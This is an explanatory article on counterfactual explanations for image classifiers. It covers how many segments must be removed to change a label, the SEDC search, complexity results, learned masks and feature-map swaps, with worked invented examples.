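# How many image regions must be removed to change an image classifier's label

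## What counts as removing a region and changing the label?

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "chihuahua" or "warplane". Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which consist of layers of filters tuned on a large collection of labelled pictures. These networks contain too many numbers for anyone to tell why a picture got its label by reading them, so researchers often cover or blur part of the picture, run the network again, and check whether the label changes. The smallest number of regions they must remove to change it depends partly on the network and partly on their conventions for what a region is, what replaces it, and which label changes count.

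### Scores and margins

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a standard image classifier, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The network takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through a series of layers. The last step, softmax, produces one number per class, and the numbers add up to one. People often call these numbers probabilities or confidences, but "class score" is safer because a network that gives scores of 0.6 may or may not be right six times in ten. The label C(I) of an image I is the class k with the highest score f_k(I).

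The highest score can be low because a thousand classes share the total. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a photograph that ResNet50, a common network, labels "ladybug" with a score of 0.46. In another example, a few small pieces of a picture still get the label "wash basin" with a score of 0.04, down from 0.6 for the whole picture.

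The label therefore depends on the margin, which is the leading class's score minus its nearest rival's. The label changes when the margin drops below zero, so a small drop in the leading score can change the label when a larger drop doesn't. Suppose, as an invented example, that "Chihuahua" scores 0.50, "French bulldog" scores 0.30, and the other classes share 0.20. If one edit takes 0.15 from "Chihuahua" and spreads nearly all of it over the other classes, "Chihuahua" still leads "French bulldog" by 0.35 to 0.31. If a second edit takes only 0.11 from "Chihuahua" but all of it goes to "French bulldog", then "French bulldog" leads by 0.41 to 0.39 and the label changes.

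Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball and recorded the classifier's top label at each position. Researchers now call the result an occlusion map. The label was "pomeranian" at most positions, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible. Covering the face had lowered the score for "pomeranian" enough for "tennis ball" to become the top label.

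### Dividing the picture into segments

A 224-by-224 picture has 50,176 pixels, and a single pixel means nothing to a person, so most work on small edits first divides the picture into segments and removes only whole segments. The crudest division is a regular grid of squares. SLIC starts from evenly spaced centres and groups each pixel with a centre close to it in both colour and position, which gives segments of roughly similar size. Quickshift links each pixel to a near neighbour in a denser part of the same colour-and-position space and then cuts the long links, which gives segments that vary more in size.

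In *Explainable image classification with evidence counterfactual* (2022), Vermeire, Brughmans and colleagues compared quickshift, SLIC and square segments on a photograph of a chihuahua. Quickshift produced separate segments for the tongue, forehead, nose, muzzle and each ear. Some SLIC segments mixed dog with background, and the squares matched the parts of the dog worst. They chose quickshift for their experiments based on this visual comparison, and acknowledged that it is hard to find a numerical measure for deciding which method is best.

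The choice of segmentation method also determines what counts as one region. A count of two segments is hard to interpret without knowing how many segments the image had and how large they were. For example, a nose that is one segment under quickshift may span four squares of a grid.

### What goes in the hole

One way to explain a label is to find what must be removed to change it. Researchers worked this out for text, where removal is easy, before applying it to segments of photographs. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost (2014) wanted to tell advertisers why a program had marked a web page as objectionable. Such a program typically receives a long list of word counts, most of them zero. Removing a word means setting its count to zero, the value it has in a document that never contained it.

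Photographs have no such value. The network's input must have a number in every position, so a removed region has to be filled with some colour, and even zero is a colour. Before any rescaling of the pixels, zero is black, and blackening part of a picture of a black cat may remove very little. Many networks first subtract the average colour of the training pictures, which makes zero a dull grey.

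Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 seemingly different explanation methods all rely on an operation they call "simulating feature removal". On their account, three choices define each method: how it removes features, which model behaviour it analyses, and how it summarises the results. For the edits here, the behaviour is the label and the summary is a set of segments, so the remaining choice is how to fill the removed regions. Some image methods in their survey use zeros or another default value, some blur the region, and one uses a generative model to create new content. They argue that the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability is to average the model's output over everything the region might plausibly have contained, given the rest of the image. That is a good standard, but nobody can list all those possibilities for a photograph,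 so in practice image methods approximate it or use something simpler.

Vermeire and colleagues tried filling removed regions with blurring, inpainting (continuing the surroundings into the hole), average colour and random colour. They chose blurring because it changed the image least visibly. The fill can considerably change how many regions must be removed, so every count needs to be reported with the fill used.

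### Flipping sets, irreducible and smallest

Martens and Provost defined an explanation as a set of words, none of them superfluous, whose removal changes the class. In one of their examples, removing the six words "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult" from a web page changes its class from adult to non-adult. Vermeire and Martens (2020) extended this definition from words to image segments in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, the preprint that preceded the 2022 article of the same title.

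Let c be the original label of image I, let E be a set of its segments, and write I \ E for the picture with those segments filled in. E is a flipping set if

C(I \ E) ≠ c.

It is an irreducible flipping set if, in addition,

C(I \ E′) = c for every proper subset E′ of E.

So putting back one or more of the removed segments restores the original label. Ramon, in *Evidence Counterfactuals for explaining predictive models on Big Data*, illustrates this with location data. A model predicts that Anna is a tourist because she visited Times Square and Dumbo. Deleting both visits changes the prediction to "NY citizen", but deleting only one does not.

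An irreducible flipping set can still be larger than necessary, because a different set with fewer segments may also change the label. Suppose a picture has three segments (face, ears and body), and the network labels it "chihuahua" when, and only when, the face is visible together with at least one of the other two. The ears and body form an irreducible flipping set, since removing only one of them leaves the label unchanged, but removing the face alone also changes the label.

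| Removed | Still visible | Label |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | face, ears, body | chihuahua |
| ears | face, body | chihuahua |
| body | face, ears | chihuahua |
| face | ears, body | other |
| ears, body | face | other |
| face, ears | body | other |
| face, body | ears | other |
| everything | nothing | other |

Five of these removals change the label. {face, ears} is a flipping set but is reducible, because removing the face alone is enough. {ears, body} is irreducible, because restoring either region brings back the label "chihuahua". It is still twice the size of {face}, the smallest flipping set in the picture. Martens and Provost call an irreducible set "minimal" and a smallest set "minimum-sized". The terms are easy to confuse, so it is worth checking which one a reported number refers to.

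The usual search removes segments until the label changes and then stops, so the set it finds can include segments that didn't need to be removed. Vermeire and colleagues checked 1,000 of their own results by testing the subsets of each set. In 805 cases, no smaller subset changed the label. In the other 195, one did, and it was on average 39% smaller. They concluded that the check is optional. That seems fair for explaining a single image, but without the check, an average of set sizes is likely to be somewhat high. The check can also be slow. A set of 13 segments has 8,177 subsets to test, which took a laptop almost eight minutes. The check also covers only subsets of the set already found, so even the 805 may not be the smallest sets that change the label in their images.

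All subsets of the removed segments have to be tested. Putting the segments back one at a time, and checking that each return restores the label, would be enough for a monotone classifier, meaning one where, once the visible part of a picture gets the original label, showing more of the picture never loses it. Image classifiers are not monotone. Kelly and Chockler found a small patch of their ladybug photograph that gets the label "ladybug" by itself. With at most 20 more pixels showing, the label became "eft" (a young newt), although the whole photograph is labelled "ladybug". Returning two segments together can therefore leave the label changed even if returning either one alone restores it.

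### Keeping the label instead of losing it

A sufficient set, by contrast, is a set of segments that keeps the original label when everything else is filled in. In the three-segment picture, {face, ears} and {face, body} are sufficient. {face} is not, even though it is the smallest set whose removal changes the label. Removing {ears, body} also changes the label, and that set isn't sufficient either.

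If the classifier is monotone, every sufficient set shares at least one segment with every flipping set. Otherwise, removing the flipping set would leave the sufficient set fully visible, and the label could not change. Kelly and Chockler prove this for sets of pixels. The guarantee does not hold for real image classifiers.

Kelly and Chockler call a flipping set "necessary" because the label changes if those pixels are removed and everything else stays in view. But one image may have several such sets, as the chihuahua does, so none of them is the only thing the label depends on. Kelly and Chockler also define a "complete" set, which is both sufficient and flipping. The set {face, ears} is complete because the classifier keeps the label when shown only those regions and changes it when they are removed. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses the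 same two definitions for medical images.

Studies also differ in how strictly they define "keeps the label". If only the label matters, the wash basin example, which kept its label with a score of 0.04, counts as sufficient. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses a stricter test, in which the visible SLIC segments, with the rest blurred, must reach more than 90% of the original score. Sets that pass this test will tend to be larger, so sizes from the two kinds of study are not comparable. Here too, a set that cannot be reduced further is not necessarily the smallest. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) describes the pixel sets that its search tool returns as approximately minimal and not necessarily the minimum, because exact computation is intractable.

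### Any other label, or a chosen one

So far any change of label has counted as a flip, which is a loose definition. When Vermeire and colleagues blurred the body of a warplane, the new label was "hummingbird". Sometimes the new label is a close relative of the old one. Kelly and Chockler removed a complete set from a picture of a colobus monkey and got "guenon", which is another monkey.

The stricter version names a target class t in advance and requires C(I \ E) = t. If t differs from c, any set that meets this requirement is also a flipping set, so the smallest such set can't be smaller than the smallest flipping set. It may be larger, because most flipping sets don't produce any particular target label, or it may not exist.

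Specifying the new label makes the question more precise. Vermeire and colleagues took a photograph labelled "military uniform" and first asked for any other label. Blurring the name tag, medal ribbons, bow tie and neck gave "mask". With "suit" as the target, the search left out the neck. With "bow tie" as the target, it blurred the ribbons and a button but not the bow tie, as one would hope. For a chihuahua photograph, the target was the runner-up label, "French bulldog", and blurring two of the 37 segments, both near the nose, was enough. When the network has made a mistake, the correct label is a natural target, because the search then shows what kept the network from choosing it. In a picture of a beacon labelled "missile", it was some clouds that looked like an exhaust plume.

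### How this differs from an adversarial perturbation

Changing a classifier's label is not hard in itself. An adversarial perturbation does it by adjusting pixel values in whatever way works, and Vermeire and Martens note that the changes are often too small to see and in extreme cases affect a single pixel. Such an attack shows that the network is fragile, but it rarely identifies anything in the picture that a person could name.

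When removing regions, an editor can change only whole segments and must replace them according to a rule set beforehand. With 37 segments and a fixed fill, there are 2^37 possible edited pictures, or about 137 billion. That is far fewer than an attacker could make by setting each of some 150,000 colour values freely. The editor also cannot paste in new objects, since, as Vermeire and colleagues point out, any picture can be given the label "zebra" if the editor is allowed to add a zebra.

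The separation isn't perfect, though. A blur adds its own texture and a black patch adds edges, and a network may respond to these as well as to the missing content. A search through thousands of combinations can also find one that changes the label because of these additions. The blurred warplane may have been labeled a hummingbird because it really does resemble one, or because the blur itself supplied some of the evidence, and we can't tell which from the change of label alone.

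## How does a search find a small set of segments to remove?

A 37-segment picture has 137 billion edited versions, too many to test, so Vermeire and colleagues use a search called SEDC (Search for EviDence Counterfactual), which Martens and Provost designed for removing words from documents. SEDC first tries removing single segments, then builds larger sets from the removals that have lowered the original class's score most. It needs only the picture, its segments, a fill for removed segments and the network's class scores, so it also works on a commercial classifier whose training pictures and weights are private, as long as the classifier returns scores with the label.

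### SEDC step by step

Let c be the original label of image I, and let f_c(I) be the score of c. The drop for a set of segments E is f_c(I) − f_c(I \ E), the amount by which removing E lowers that score. The search then runs as follows.

1. Remove each segment on its own and run the network on each edited picture.
2. If any of these removals changes the label, stop. Otherwise put every single segment into a pool, together with its drop.
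3. Take the set with the largest drop out of the pool. Add one more segment to it in every possible way, and run the network on each of the resulting sets.
4. If any of these sets changes the label, stop. Otherwise put them all into the pool and go back to step 3.

SEDC always finishes a round before it stops, so it may find several sets of the same size that change the label. It then picks the one that most reduces the score of the originally predicted class.

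Because the pool holds sets of different sizes, SEDC can return to a smaller set. After testing some sets of three segments, for example, it expands a pair from an earlier round if that pair has the largest drop in the pool. A search without a pool could only keep adding segments to one set. The pool also ensures that SEDC, given unlimited time, will find a flipping set in any picture that has one, because it discards a set only after testing every way of adding one segment to it. That could take far too long, and some pictures may have no flipping set, so Vermeire and colleagues suggest limiting the number of rounds or the computing time.

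### A search on four segments

Take an invented picture with segments A, B, C and D. The network gives its original class 0.60 and the nearest rival 0.25, and the same rival stays in second place or takes the lead throughout. SEDC makes these tests:

| Round | Removed | Original class | Rival | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | nothing | 0.60 | 0.25 | |
| 1 | A | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 1 | B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
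| 1 | C | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 1 | D | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 2 | A, B | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 2 | A, C | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2 | A, D | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 3 | A, B, D | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Removing any one of the four segments doesn't change the label, so after four calls to the network all four go into the pool. A has the largest drop, so SEDC expands it to {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D}. The original class still scores highest after each pair is removed, though only narrowly for two of them. The pool now holds B, C, D and the three pairs, and {A, B} has the largest drop. SEDC uses two more calls to test adding C or D to it. Removing {A, B, D} leaves the original class ahead by 0.37 to 0.36, but removing {A, B, C} puts it behind by 0.25 to 0.45, so SEDC returns {A, B, C} after nine calls.

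That is one more segment than necessary. Removing only B and C would change the label, since it would give the original class 0.40 and the rival 0.42. SEDC never tests this pair because it would first have to expand B or C, and each of them has a smaller drop than any of the pairs containing A. It would have gone back to B only if all three of those pairs had left the original class above 0.50.

The effect of removing A overlaps with the effects of removing the other segments. At the start, the original class leads by 0.35. Removing A alone reduces the lead by 0.23, B by 0.20, and C by 0.17. Removing A and B together reduces it by only 0.33, less than the 0.43 sum of their separate effects and too little to change the label, perhaps because they contain some of the same evidence, such as two halves of one ear. B and C don't overlap, so removing both reduces the lead by the full 0.37 and changes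 the label. SEDC starts with A because it has the largest effect alone, but that effect is a poor predictor of how much removing A adds once another segment is gone.

SEDC can return a larger set than necessary only when that set has three or more segments. It returns a pair only after each segment has failed on its own, so no smaller set would work, though another pair might. Removing the two segments near the chihuahua's nose was enough to produce "French bulldog", so with that segmentation and that blur, removing just one segment would not have produced that label.

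### Aiming at a chosen label

To reach a target class t, Vermeire and colleagues use a variant called SEDC-T. It stops only when the network returns t, and it ranks the sets in its pool by

f_t(I \ E) − f_c(I \ E),

the target's score minus the original class's score. If several sets reach the target in the same round, it can choose the one that raises the target's score most.

The new ranking can change which segment the search expands first. Suppose the invented picture had a fifth segment, E, whose removal gave 0.45 for the original class and 0.41 for the rival. SEDC would still expand A first, because removing A lowers the original class's score further. With the rival as its target, SEDC-T would start with E, which leaves a gap of only 0.04, compared with 0.12 for A. Plain SEDC ignores this gap, even though the label depends on it. When any new label will do, there is no single rival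 to measure against, and the highest-scoring other class can change from one removal to the next.

On the original four segments, SEDC-T does no better than SEDC. It starts with A, then reaches a tie between {A, B} and {A, C}, which are both 0.02 short of the target. If it takes {A, B}, it reaches {A, B, C} after nine calls, as SEDC did.

A set that produces some third label goes back into the pool, and SEDC-T may build on it later. The ranking doesn't use the third label's score. If the target class scores 0.35, the original class 0.20 and a third class 0.40, the set ranks well at +0.15, but the network still returns the third label. So a steady increase in the difference between the target and original scores doesn't guarantee that the search is about to succeed, and on some images the search never succeeds.

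### The number of classifier calls

Running the network takes up nearly all of the search time, so the number of calls is a good measure of cost. Suppose the search never goes back to an earlier set. With l segments, round 1 takes l calls. Round 2 takes l − 1, because one segment has already gone, and each later round takes one fewer than the round before. A set of k segments turns up in round k, after

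l + (l − 1) + … + (l − k + 1) = kl − k(k − 1)/2

calls. For the four-segment picture this gives 3 × 4 − 3 = 9. With 37 segments, it gives 73 calls for a set of two and 175 for a set of five, the figures that Vermeire and colleagues report as minimums. Going back adds more calls, and some of them may be repeats, because the published pseudo-code doesn't check whether it has already tested a set. If SEDC had gone back to B in the example, it would have tested {A, B} a second time.

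Testing every set of up to five segments out of 37 would take

37 + 666 + 7,770 + 66,045 + 435,897 = 510,415

calls. Vermeire and colleagues' laptop needed almost eight minutes for 8,177 edited pictures, or about 17 a second. At that rate, 73 calls take about four seconds, 175 take ten, and 510,415 take more than eight hours. Their measured times fit this estimate well: on 200 ImageNet pictures, SEDC had a median time of 3.62 seconds and a mean of 6.57. The mean is higher because a few pictures need many segments, typically those where the evidence for the label is plentiful and spread over the whole image.

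By the same arithmetic, an exhaustive search is sometimes practical. Testing every segment and every pair takes 703 calls, or about 40 seconds on that laptop. Adding every set of three brings the total to 8,473 calls, which take a little over eight minutes. When the flipping sets are small, it is therefore feasible to find the true minimum for a few dozen pictures. In the invented picture, an exhaustive search in order of size would have found {B, C} in at most ten calls, while SEDC took nine calls to find a worse set.

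### Checking for spare segments

Since {A, B, C} contains a smaller flipping set, testing its subsets would reveal the mistake. The search has already tested {A, B} and {A, C}, so it needs only one more call to test {B, C}.

The check takes much longer for larger sets, because each extra segment roughly doubles the number of subsets to test. A set of 13 segments has 2^13 = 8,192 subsets. Leaving out the empty set, the full set and the 13 single segments, which SEDC has already tested, gives 8,177. When Vermeire and colleagues ran an earlier version of the check for their 2020 preprint, they limited each check to 15 seconds. That was too short for one set of 16 segments, with 65,518 subsets to test, and one of 23 segments, with 8,388,583. At 17 calls a second, the larger one would have taken between five and six days.

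In the later test of 1,000 pictures, the check shrank 195 sets by an average of 39.05%, and only 26 of them lost more than half their segments. The average reduction over all 1,000 pictures was a little under 8%. SEDC can't return a pair of segments when one of them would be enough, so all 195 sets must have had at least three segments. Among sets of three or more, the share that could shrink was therefore probably higher than one in five.

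The earlier test, on 100 pictures of cats, gave a very different rate. The check found a smaller set for two pictures, found none for 96, and did not finish on the other two. The later test used 50 pictures from each of 20 classes, from acoustic guitars to warplanes, so the kind of picture may explain part of the difference. Rates of 2% and 19.5% in two collections give little basis for guessing the rate in a third.

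### Why there is no fast exact method

For some classifiers, the greedy approach finds the best set. A linear classifier with two classes adds up a fixed contribution from each input and compares the total with a threshold, so the best k inputs to change are the k with the largest contributions. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They also show that the smallest change can be found quickly for a decision tree, and prove that the problem is hard for neural networks.

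Given a classifier, an input made up of zeros and ones, and a number k, the "minimum change required" problem is to decide whether changing at most k of the input's values can change the output. To apply this to pictures, let each value be 0 if a segment is in place and 1 if it has been removed. An intact picture is then all zeros, and changing a value means removing a segment, so the problem is to decide whether the picture has a flipping set of at most k segments. For the invented picture, the answer is no for k = 1 and yes for k = 2.

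This problem is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of fully connected layers. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is the flipping set, and checking it takes one call to the classifier. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A method is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

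The proof uses an older problem called vertex cover. Given points joined by links, the task is to decide whether some set of at most k points includes at least one end of every link. In a chain of four points, for example, the two middle points touch all three links. Barceló and colleagues show how to turn any such diagram into a network with one input per point. The network's output changes exactly when the points with changed inputs touch every link. A fast method for finding the smallest change in every network would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly, and vertex cover is known to be NP-complete.

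This proof needs only networks with a few layers. For pictures, k is often small, but trying every set of up to k segments still takes roughly l^k calls, so the number of calls rises steeply with each extra segment. Vertex cover has a much faster method, whose running time grows with 2^k but only in proportion to the size of the diagram. Barceló and colleagues' more detailed results suggest that no method this fast exists for deep networks. Under an unproven assumption about the classes of problems involved, they also show that finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of six, when the weights have a limited number of digits.

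Checking a set that has already been found is also hard. Kelly and Chockler study the problem of deciding whether a given set of pixels is an irreducible flipping set for a given classifier and picture. One call to the classifier shows whether removing the set changes the label, but ruling out every smaller set inside it is difficult. If one of those smaller sets also changes the label, it proves that the answer is no, as {B, C} does for {A, B, C}. If the answer is yes, there is no known evidence that can always be checked as quickly. Kelly and Chockler prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest in co-NP, the class of problems where every "no" has evidence that can be checked quickly.

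Kelly and Chockler's proof builds on one for sufficient sets in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024). In the earlier proof, Chockler and colleagues take a logical formula and construct an artificial classifier with one input per variable. If no combination of true and false values satisfies the formula, the classifier gives the original label only when every input is visible, so the full set of inputs is an irreducible sufficient set. If some combination does satisfy it, either a smaller set of inputs is sufficient or the full set isn't. A fast method for recognising irreducible sufficient sets would therefore also give a fast method for recognising unsatisfiable formulas, and recognising those is a co-NP-complete problem. Kelly and Chockler extend the result to flipping sets by swapping visible and removed inputs and reversing the output.

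These theorems imply that, unless most computer scientists are wrong, no method can quickly find the smallest set for every possible network, including networks built to encode a difficult puzzle. A network trained on photographs may be much easier to deal with, and Barceló and colleagues name the focus on worst cases as a limitation. The theorems also concern how the number of steps grows, which matters little for a set of two segments out of 37. But without a general method that is both fast and exact, people who want answers for thousands of pictures use heuristics, which usually give good results but don't guarantee the smallest set.

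### A different shortcut

SEDC saves classifier calls by following one promising set at a time. Chockler and colleagues built a tool called ReX that instead tests every combination of a few large pieces. It cuts the picture into four random rectangles, which have only 15 non-empty combinations. It then gives each rectangle a "responsibility" of 1/(m + 1), where m is the smallest number of other rectangles that ReX must remove before removing this one changes the label. A rectangle whose removal alone changes the label scores 1, and one that requires removing one other rectangle first scores 1/2.

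In the invented picture with four segments, B and C would score 1/2 each, because they change the label as a pair. A would score at most 1/3, because no pair containing A changes the label. This scoring improves on SEDC by reversing its order and ranking B and C above A. However, the number of combinations doubles with every extra piece, so ReX has to keep the number of pieces small.

The search repeatedly cuts the important rectangles into four until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels. It then repeats the process from other random cuts and averages the results to rank the pixels. The number of calls to the classifier grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. The method relies on the most important pixels lying inside the most important rectangles. Chockler and colleagues accept that this can fail in principle, especially for adversarial images, but say they don't encounter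 it in practice.

ReX was made to find sufficient sets, but Kelly and Chockler also use its ranking to find flipping sets. They take the pixels in order, adding each one to a blank picture and removing it from the full photograph, until the classifier gives the original label to the filled-in picture and a different label to the photograph. With 20 random starts, finding all their types of set took about six seconds per image for ResNet50 on a powerful graphics processor. The resulting pixels form a flipping set, but some may be unnecessary, since the search follows a fixed order and doesn't try leaving any out. SEDC measures every remaining segment again after each removal. The extra calls to the classifier appear worthwhile, because removing the top segments in a fixed ranking by LIME, SHAP or occlusion, three common ways of scoring segments, often fails to change the label.

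## How do learned masks and region swaps find small edits?

SEDC can remove only whole, predefined segments. If the pixels that matter most for "chihuahua" form a strip across three segments, SEDC has to remove all three, including the parts that don't matter. Mask optimisation searches for the region's shape as well as its position. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give every pixel a value between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the original remains. They adjust all the values together to lower the class score while removing as little as possible.

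### Learning a mask by gradient descent

Let m(u) be the mask's value at pixel u. Where m(u) = 1, the picture stays as it was, and where m(u) = 0, the fill replaces it completely. If the fill is a constant colour μ, the edited pixel is

m(u) · I(u) + (1 − m(u)) · μ,

so a value of 0.7 mixes 70% of the original with 30% of the fill. Fong and Vedaldi mostly use a blur that widens as m(u) falls, up to a standard deviation of ten pixels. (Their printed formula has the blur widening as m(u) rises, but the rest of the paper makes sense only the other way round.)

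The in-between values make gradient descent possible. SEDC has to remove a segment to see its effect. With a mask, one backward pass through the network calculates how a slight change in each value would affect the score. The method then moves every value slightly in the direction that helps, and repeats both steps 300 times per picture. It needs the network's gradients, despite the "black boxes" in the paper's title, so it wouldn't work on a commercial classifier that returns only scores.

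In its simplest form, the quantity to minimise is

λ · Σ (1 − m(u)) + f_c(I_m),

where I_m is the edited picture. The sum measures how much of the picture the mask removes, f_c(I_m) is the score that the original class still has, and λ sets the price of removal.

This objective turned out to be easy to exploit. On a picture of a cup, the mask lowered the score by adding swirls along the rim. On a picture of a pole, it drew sharp edges in the sky and left the pole alone. Such a mask is closer to an adversarial perturbation than to a removal. Fong and Vedaldi therefore minimise a longer expression:

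λ₁ · Σ (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ · Σ |∇m(u)|³ + the average of f_c over small shifts of the picture.

The new middle term penalises roughness. ∇m(u) is the difference between neighbouring mask values, and cubing it penalises sharp edges more than gradual ones. A drop from 1 to 0 in a single step adds 1 to the penalty before weighting, while the same drop in ten steps of 0.1 adds only 0.01. The last term shifts the picture at random by up to three pixels in each direction, so that the mask can't depend on lining up exactly with particular pixels. The mask is also coarse, with only 28 by 28 values, which the method enlarges eightfold and smooths before applying them.

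The size of the learned mask depends heavily on λ₁, the weight on the area term, which is 0.0001 by default. If the area term adds up the 784 coarse values, as the formula suggests, removing one whole cell adds 0.0001 to the loss and removing the entire picture adds 0.078. Suppose one mask removes 40 cells and leaves the class with a score of 0.20, while another removes 100 cells and leaves a score of 0.02. Ignoring roughness, their losses are 0.204 and 0.030, so the larger mask has the lower loss even if the smaller one already changes the label. With λ₁ at 0.01, the losses would be 0.60 and 1.02, and the smaller mask would have the lower loss. No term refers to the rival class, so nothing in the loss makes the optimisation stop when the label changes.

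### Testing whether the deletions are minimal

Fong and Vedaldi tested whether their masks pick out smaller regions than other heat maps do. They cut off each map at eleven intensity levels, drew the tightest box around what was left, blurred the picture inside the box, and ran GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, on the result. For each map, they looked for the smallest box that suppressed the class score by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%, where 100% is the drop from blurring the whole picture. On average, the learned masks gave the smallest boxes for all four percentages. The paper plots the box sizes but doesn't list them.

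That is decent evidence that the masks find the pixels that matter, but it doesn't show how small a label-changing edit can be, because a box around two separate spots also includes everything between them. The score is also the wrong thing to measure if the question is about labels, since Kelly and Chockler's "wash basin" lost 93% of its score and kept its label.

Fong and Vedaldi report label changes in one experiment, on 5,000 pictures they had altered with adversarial noise so that the network misclassified them. Applying masks learned against the false label restored the network's original label in 40.64% of cases. They also found that the penalties on area and roughness led to poor masks when the object was very small, a weakness that matters for small edits.

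Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, define the "smallest destroying region" as the smallest region whose removal prevents a confident classification, and the "smallest sufficient region" as the smallest that allows one by itself. In a photograph of a seal, parts of the face with whiskers were enough for a score above 90%, while the destroying region was much larger. Dabkowski and Gal look for a region that works well as both, much like Kelly and Chockler's complete sets. They train a second network to produce the mask directly, which avoids hundreds of steps for every picture.

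A destroying region isn't necessarily a flipping set, because the original class can still come first with a low score.

### Fixing the area first

The price λ₁ has no natural value, and changing it changes the size of the mask. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, remove this choice by fixing the mask's area in advance. In their main version, the mask marks what to keep. For each share a of the picture's area, they look for the smooth mask m_a of exactly that size that gives the class its highest score. They then repeat the search over different areas and take

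a* = min{a : f_c(I kept only inside m_a) ≥ s},

where s is a chosen score, for example a fraction of the original one. To hold the area at its target, they sort the mask's values and penalise any difference from a sequence of zeros and ones with the required number of ones. This also pushes the values away from the middle of the range, so the mask has a clearer boundary.

Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation* also includes a version that minimizes the output when the marked area is removed, and another that maximizes the difference between the outputs with the area kept and with it removed. If the sweep over areas stopped at the first change of label, the removal version would come close to measuring the smallest area whose removal changes the label. Gradient descent might still miss a smaller mask, and the smoothness requirement excludes thin or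 ragged shapes.

In all these mask methods, an edit is an area, often with soft edges, and its size can't be reliably converted into a number of segments. In a picture with 37 segments, the average segment covers 2.7% of the area. A mask covering 5% could match two segments almost exactly, or touch six around the eyes and nose without covering any of them completely. SEDC would have to remove all six to cover the same pixels, although removing two other segments might be enough to change the label.

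### Swapping regions with another picture

Masks and segment removal take evidence away, so they can reach a new label only if what remains supports it. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) add evidence from a second picture that has the target label. They swap cells of a feature map rather than pixels. A feature map is a coarse grid in the later layers of a convolutional network, and each cell is a list of numbers describing part of the picture. Each edit replaces one cell of the original picture's map with a cell from any position in the second picture's map.

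The search is greedy. For photographs of birds, the grid has 7 by 7 cells, so there are 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible single swaps. The method tries each one by running only the layers after the feature map, then keeps the swap that raises the target's score most. It repeats this, leaving out the swaps it has already made, until the label changes. As with SEDC, the final set of swaps can be larger than necessary.

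A faster version replaces the exhaustive test with gradient descent. On the bird images, it found the same solution as the exhaustive test in 79.98% of cases. Both versions need access to the network's internals, because they read a feature map, change it and feed it back in. They also need a suitable second picture.

| Pictures | Grid | Target class | Mean swaps | Share of grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
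| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 4 × 4 | random | 2.67 | 17% |
| Sanskrit characters (Omniglot) | 4 × 4 | random | 1.46 | 9% |
| Birds (CUB) | 7 × 7 | random | 7.4 | 15% |
| Birds (CUB) | 7 × 7 | similar species | 5.3 | 11% |

Birds needed almost three times as many swaps as digits on average, mostly because their images were divided into a finer grid. As a share of the grid, the two are nearly the same (calculated from the published averages). The Sanskrit characters needed the fewest swaps, perhaps because their network was much less accurate (66.8%, against 98.4% for the digits) and often gave two characters similar scores, so a small edit could change the label.

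Each cell also depends on more of the picture than its place in the grid suggests. The bird classifier was VGG-16, and by the standard calculation each cell in its final 7-by-7 grid draws on up to 212 by 212 pixels of a 224-by-224 picture. Most of the influence probably comes from the middle of that area, but swapping a cell is still much less local than blurring one forty-ninth of the photograph. The edited feature map also may not correspond to any possible photograph. Goyal and colleagues show composite pictures with one bird's patch pasted onto another, but only as illustrations.

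The swaps seem to land on relevant places. On an artificial test with one coloured shape in a 3-by-3 grid, the method always found the right cells, and on the bird photographs the chosen regions lay on the bird 97% of the time. The choice of cell depends heavily on the target species. The best first cell to overwrite matched in 78% of comparisons between pictures of the same target species, but in only 42% of comparisons between different target species.

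A swap isn't comparable to a removal because it takes away old evidence and adds new evidence at the same time. In one of their examples, the network had labelled a red-winged blackbird "Bronzed Cowbird", probably because the red spot on its wing was hard to see. The swap copied in a red spot from another blackbird. Removing segments could not have supplied the spot, though it might have led to the right label by hiding whatever looked like a cowbird. We therefore can't infer much from an average of 5.3 swaps about how many segments SEDC would have needed to remove.

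### Requiring the parts to match

Some swaps make no sense as explanations. In one of the bird examples, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, discourage this by adding a second term to the search. Each swap now receives the score

log(target's score) + 0.4 · log(match),

where "match" estimates how likely the two cells are to show the same part. The estimate comes from a separate network trained without labels, which tends to describe two beaks similarly even if they belong to different species. The bird classifier itself is poor at this, because its training taught it to tell beaks apart.

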